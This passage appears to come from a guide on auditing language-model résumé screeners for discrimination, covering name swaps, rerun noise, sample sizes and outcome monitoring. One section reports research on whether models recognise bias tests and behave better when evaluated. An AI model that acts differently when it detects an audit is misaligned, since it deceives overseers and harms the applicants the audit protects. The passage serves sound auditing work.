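The first step is to sort applicants' details into three lists: those that should affect an applicant's chances, those that must not, and those that people at the company disagree about. For a nursing job, a licence belongs on the first list and the applicant's name on the second. A two-year career break may well start on the third. The employer has to settle such disputes before testing. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that the model marks down career breaks can't say whether that is a fault. The employer should also decide how to treat two equally good applicants, for instance by interviewing both.

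The positive control then tests whether the model uses the first list. It should include applications that differ in small ways that matter to the employer, as well as applications for the wrong job. It also has to use the same answer format as the real screener. Roy and colleagues compared six formats, including yes-or-no decisions, scores and rankings, and found that the choice affected how well the models distinguished qualifications.

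Yashwant and colleagues recommend also including unqualified applicants in the name swaps. A screener might advance every qualified applicant under every name, but also advance unqualified applicants from one favoured group. An audit limited to qualified applicants would miss this.

### Swapping names, cues and positions

The names in an audit have to suit the place where the employer recruits. Roy and colleagues, working in India, tested surnames associated with legally protected castes as well as names that signal race and ethnicity. They could not have checked for caste bias with only the usual American name lists. They found little or no name bias in their four models.

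An auditor can test proxy cues by changing one detail at a time to find out which matters, then changing several together to imitate a real application. If a language model writes the altered versions, it may accidentally change the qualifications as well. Yashwant and colleagues check for this by comparing each version's match score with the original's, but a lower score could mean either that the rewriting weakened the résumé or that the screener is biased against the new cue. People who don't know the purpose of the audit could compare the qualifications instead.

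An audit must also put every group's names on the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally failed to do this in a side test of different prompt wordings. The applications with Black names had an average baseline rating of 2.96 out of 5, while those with White names averaged 3.39. This difference produced an apparent penalty for Black names, which vanished when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

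If the real screener compares candidates, the auditor should also swap their order and labels and report how often the winner changes. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking tests, being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The margins of error are too wide to establish that order mattered more, but auditors should test it separately.

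### Rerunning unchanged applications

Rerunning identical inputs shows how many discordant pairs would occur by chance. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this by running a simulated clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. The agent's actions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs of the same case, and the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models.

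It is tempting to conclude that a name has no effect if swapping it changes decisions about as often as rerunning does. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is wrong. Let *p* be an applicant's chance of a yes under one name and *q* the chance under another. The expected share of discordant pairs is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½ [2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*q* − *p*)²

The two terms in square brackets are the rates at which reruns of each version disagree. Swapping the name adds only the square of the callback gap. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 60%, reruns disagree 50% and 48% of the time, an average of 49%. Swapping the name changes 50% of decisions, only one point more, although the gap is ten points. Counting the changes in each direction reveals the full gap, because 30% of pairs favour the second name and 20% favour the first.

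An auditor needs to rerun the model on the same résumés to see how much an individual applicant's result depends on luck, and to measure the callback gap to see whether one group gains on average.

When an audit compares many groups, the spread between their highest and lowest scores should be compared with the spread of the same number of reruns. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that in an early draft they divided the spread of six groups by the difference between two reruns. The result was about 2.4, which they took for substantial bias. But six random scores have a spread about 2.25 times as large as two random scores, even without any bias.

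If decisions vary too much, the employer can run each application several times and take the majority answer. With five runs, this removed 39% of the clinical agent's disagreement. Setting the temperature to zero removed all of it in three of the four locally run models, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave varying answers.

### From the prompt to the whole procedure

The audit should use the same prompt that will be used to screen real applicants, including the company description, scoring rules and pass mark. A simpler prompt can hide a gap between groups, as it did in the experiment by Karvonen and Marks. The auditor should then vary the conditions that will change in use, such as the job, the location and the share of applicants who pass, and report each result separately. Gaebler and colleagues warn that results may depend on both the task and the applicants, so a vendor's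 audit for one customer may not hold for another.

Even a well-tested model can be part of a discriminatory procedure. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that software for reading résumés may show no bias on its own but contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking method and pass mark. Suppose the software doesn't recognise some foreign degrees and leaves the education field blank. The model gives every blank field the same low score, and a filter rejects everyone below a fixed mark. This puts graduates of foreign universities at a disadvantage, even though each part applies the same rule to everyone.

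To find such faults, the auditor has to submit ordinary files through the application website and record the final outcome, including errors and refusals. If people review the shortlist, the test should include them, since biased advice can shift their choices. Sharma and Molamohammadi also note that vendors keep updating their software and thresholds, while rules such as New York's require only an annual audit. An employer can keep a fixed set of test applications and resubmit them whenever the model, prompt, file reader or pass mark changes.

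### Monitoring real outcomes

Swaps can test only the cues that somebody chose, so the employer also has to track what happens to real applicants. Rozado recommends hiding group cues from the model while tracking results by group. Hiding cues is not enough on its own. In the teaching applications, removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs had little effect on the adverse impact ratios. To track results by group, the employer needs applicants to state their group voluntarily, in a record that the screener can't read.

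The employer should compare groups within each position, because pooled rates can hide a disadvantage. Many positions have too few applicants for a reliable comparison, but the employer can combine their results without pooling their rates. For each position, the employer calculates how many people from a group would advance if all applicants advanced at the same rate, subtracts this from the actual number, and then adds up the differences across positions. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard statistical method, is based on this idea.

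In the earlier invented example of a vendor with a warehouse job and a finance job, the pooled rates seemed to favour Black applicants. The differences show otherwise:

| Job | Black applicants | Share of everyone who advanced | Black applicants expected to advance | Actually advanced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 | 80% | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Finance | 100 | 33.3% | 33.3 | 20 | −13.3 |

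The total is about 13 fewer Black applicants than expected. Gaps in opposite directions at different positions can cancel out in this total, so larger positions also need separate figures.

A gap between groups in real outcomes doesn't show what caused it. If swapping details such as names on the résumés didn't change the model's judgments, the next possible causes to check are the screening criteria and differences between the applicants.

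### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap the employer wants to detect and on how often the two versions of an application receive different decisions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a paper on testing video software, gives a formula for the smallest gap that McNemar's test can reliably detect. Rearranged to give the number of pairs *n*, it is

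*n* ≈ (1.960 + 0.842)² × *d* / *g*²

Here *d* is the share of discordant pairs and *g* is the callback gap, both as fractions. The number 1.960 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, so four out of five audits would detect a true gap of this size.

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, 5.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs were discordant. With that share, the formula gives:

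- one-point gap: 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.01² ≈ 4,550 pairs
- two-point gap: 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 pairs

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. With 4,550 pairs, about 264 would be discordant, and a one-point gap would split them roughly 155 to 109. With no gap, each side would be expected to get 132, with a standard deviation of about 8, so a split this uneven would be unlikely to arise by chance.

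Other models in the same audit had different shares of discordant pairs, which changes the numbers considerably:

| Model | Discordant pairs | Pairs needed for a one-point gap | Pairs needed for a two-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.3% | 1,800 | 450 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.8% | 4,550 | 1,140 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 11.7% | 9,200 | 2,300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2% | 11,900 | 3,000 |

An employer won't know the share in advance, so a trial with a few hundred pairs is a sensible start.

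A small audit that finds no significant bias is weak evidence that the model is unbiased. Suppose a vendor tests 100 pairs with GPT-3.5-turbo and gets six discordant ones, about the expected number. The result would be statistically significant only if all six favoured the same group. In the full audit, 68% of the discordant pairs favoured White names. At that rate, all six would favour the same group only about 10% of the time, so the vendor would probably report no significant bias in a model that has some.

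Even an audit that finds no gap across 500 résumé pairs has a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points in either direction. That is as large as the gap favouring White applicants that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. Showing that a gap is below one point takes about 5,000 pairs, even if the true gap is zero. The hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found across several tasks ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, so an audit that can detect only gaps above 5 points would miss most of them.

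*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing model fairness, labels any result from fewer than 25 pairs an insufficient sample. By its calculations, detecting even a three-to-one imbalance takes about 30 discordant pairs. If 5.8% of pairs are discordant, that requires testing more than 500 pairs.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Twenty name swaps on one résumé provide less information than one swap on each of twenty résumés. If each résumé supplies *m* pairs whose results have correlation *ρ*, the auditor should multiply the required number of pairs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 pairs per résumé and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, and 4,550 pairs become nearly 22,000. The effect can also be small. Gao and colleagues used each job posting four times, but accounting for the repetition hardly changed the margin of error for GPT-3.5-turbo.

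Testing many cues also increases the number of résumé pairs needed, because some cues will seem to matter by chance and correcting for this requires a stricter significance threshold. An auditor who tests 20 cues and uses the simplest correction, dividing the 5% significance level by 20, needs about 8,700 pairs per cue to detect a one-point gap.

These numbers are large, but they would be much larger without pairing. If the auditor used different résumés for each group, as Bertrand and Mullainathan had to, detecting a one-point gap at GPT-3.5-turbo's 91% yes rate would take about 12,900 applications per group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing typically cut the required sample by about half in general tests of language models.

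Auditors can also plant a known bias in the data and check whether their analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered 96% of a large planted disparity but couldn't distinguish disparities a tenth or a fifth of that size from zero.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a bias test might behave better during the test than with real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each of five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request contained four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality, and to 0% when the request contained a single application. Ordinary audits, which send one application at a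 time, may therefore be less obvious to models than someone who knows the research would expect.

Models' answers about whether a request is a test depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the researchers offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as a multiple-choice option, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests in which all the names came from the same group. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) confirm that leading models can often recognise evaluations, but also find that a question that works well with one model can do little better than chance with another.

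A model's ability to recognize an audit matters only if it changes the model's decisions. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount, and the average gap by race was $36. When the requests also described different situations, the average gap was $121.

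Lukk considers that the models may have recognised the obvious version as a test, but also that equal shares are correct for identical requests. Part of the increase may also be noise. The figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so random variation can only raise them, and it is greater when the requests differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results also weaken the case that models hide a racial preference. The models they tested always ranked otherwise identical applications equally, whether they differed in the race suggested by the name or in a detail such as a hobby. They also found no significant race gap in the disguised hiring test, which should have revealed a hidden preference.

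Other experiments varied the cues that a model was being tested. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that six open models used "they" more and "he" less when prompts mentioned gender or looked more like test questions. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how models' own values affect their answers, reports that a note announcing an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested. These findings are compatible, since an explicit note may work as an instruction to be careful, while a model's own passing remark may have no effect.

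None of this shows that screeners routinely hide bias during audits, but disguising the test takes little effort. The auditor can submit the two versions of an application in separate requests, mixed in with real applications, without adding any mention of fairness to the real prompt. Running an undisguised test as well would show whether the disguise changes the results.

### What developers' tests and policies can show

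Companies that build general-purpose models also test them for discrimination. The 2023 study by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic is an early example, but its questions described each person in a single paragraph, far less than a real application contains. A developer's results can help an employer choose which models to audit, but they can't replace a test with the employer's own prompt and applicants.

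An employer should also read the developer's current usage policy, which may restrict using the model for employment decisions or require human review. However, following the policy doesn't show that the screener judges applicants well.

### How far the results reach beyond hiring

Rozado's second study covered 24 decisions about people, 12 of them good for the person chosen and 12 bad. Models significantly favoured women in 10 of the 12 good outcomes, including mortgages, asylum and child custody. The exceptions were two medical decisions, who should get an organ transplant and who should be treated first. Among the bad outcomes, the only significant difference was that models more often blamed men for relationship conflicts.

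Some of the preference for women came from a line stating each person's gender. Without that line, women's share of the good outcomes fell from 56.4% to 54.1%. A slight disadvantage for White people disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating ethnicity. Language models also wrote the documents, so the exact percentages may not apply to real mortgages or asylum claims.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant group differences in lending or medical triage either. But their ranking tests in those areas were too imprecise to rule out gaps as large as those Lukk reported for charitable aid. Morla and colleagues tested the same three kinds of decision and found small but consistent effects only in hiring, where White men's names scored lowest.

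The size and direction of a bias don't carry over reliably from one decision to another. An audit of a model's promotion decisions would not show how it chooses people for layoffs. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, makes the same point about hiring and credit.

The checking procedure carries over better to medical diagnosis, but the list of factors allowed to affect the decision has to change. Sex and age should not affect who gets an accounting job, but they can affect which diagnosis is likely. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore listed in advance the cases where a difference between groups would be medically defensible.

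### Objections

Human recruiters are biased too, so replacing them with an imperfect model could still make hiring fairer. This is a good reason to compare the two on the same vacancies. Existing experiments don't show which is fairer, because those on employers and those on models used different jobs and applicants. The comparison should also consider how widely a bias spreads, since a popular model could repeat the same mistake at many companies, while a recruiter's prejudice affects only the applications they read. However, a model is much easier to test and correct than hundreds of recruiters.

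Most of the gaps in recent models are small, but how much a small gap matters depends on the share of applicants who advance. If 50% of one group and 49% of another pass, the adverse impact ratio is 98%. If 2% and 1% pass, the gap is still one percentage point, but the second group's chances are half as good as the first's. In either case, with 10,000 applicants per group, 100 fewer people in the second group get an interview. An employer with limited time may be right to deal with order effects or poor judgment of qualifications first, if those affect more people.

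Invented applications are a more serious weakness. They often resemble each other closely, which can exaggerate the influence of a name or of the order. They can also understate bias. Rozado notes that men and women may describe their achievements differently in real university applications, a difference his generated documents would not capture. Where privacy law allows, employers can avoid much of this problem by using their own past applications with the names changed, as Gaebler and colleagues did with the teaching applications.

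The hardest objection is that equal treatment is only one idea of fairness. Rozado contrasts individual fairness, which treats people alike whatever their group, with group fairness, which may treat them differently to make outcomes more equal. Even measures of accuracy can conflict. In this invented example, a screener advances 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones from each group:

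| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants advanced | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants advanced | 8 | 14 |
| Share of those advanced who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

The screener makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but group B applicants who advance are less likely to be qualified. Group B's adverse impact ratio is only 68%. When groups differ in the share of qualified members, a screener that advances some qualified and some unqualified people can't equalise all three figures across groups: the rate at which qualified people advance, the rate at which unqualified people advance, and the share of advanced people who are qualified.

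A name swap tests only whether the name itself changes the result, so it can't settle whether the name should. Someone who wants to give a disadvantaged group extra help may reject the standard that names should make no difference, but still has a reason to run the test. The model may favour that group too much or too little, or even put it at a disadvantage, and this can change with the next version. An employer who wants to favour a group, where the law allows it, should choose the method and the amount openly.

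### Who should decide the criteria

Consistency checks can't show whether the criteria are good. A screener that rejects everyone with a career break could pass every consistency check and still turn away many excellent nurses who took time off to care for a relative.

Lukk's experiment found a similar consistency across models and tasks. The models gave people whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, $469 more on average than people who had made a poor choice. People who had made a poor choice received $691 more than people with a stigmatised problem such as alcoholism. Among people with stigmatised problems, those already trying to recover received $795 more than those who weren't. These differences resemble how people tend to judge who deserves help, but Lukk doesn't assume that models should copy human judgments here. Whether a charity should give less to someone who lost a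 job through drinking depends on what the charity is for.

An employer can use evidence to inform these choices, for example by checking whether nurses with career breaks perform worse, at least among those it has hired. But evidence can't determine how strongly to prefer a candidate who is ready to start now over one who will be better after a year of training, because that depends on what the employer needs and what it is willing to provide.

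The employer should make these decisions, within the law, because it chooses whom to hire and answers for the result. It should consult people who do the job, because they know which requirements are necessary, and workers' representatives, who may notice burdens managers overlook. A model can suggest criteria, but a named person should approve each one and record the reason. Telling applicants the main criteria would also let them point out when a requirement makes no sense or the screener has misread their experience.
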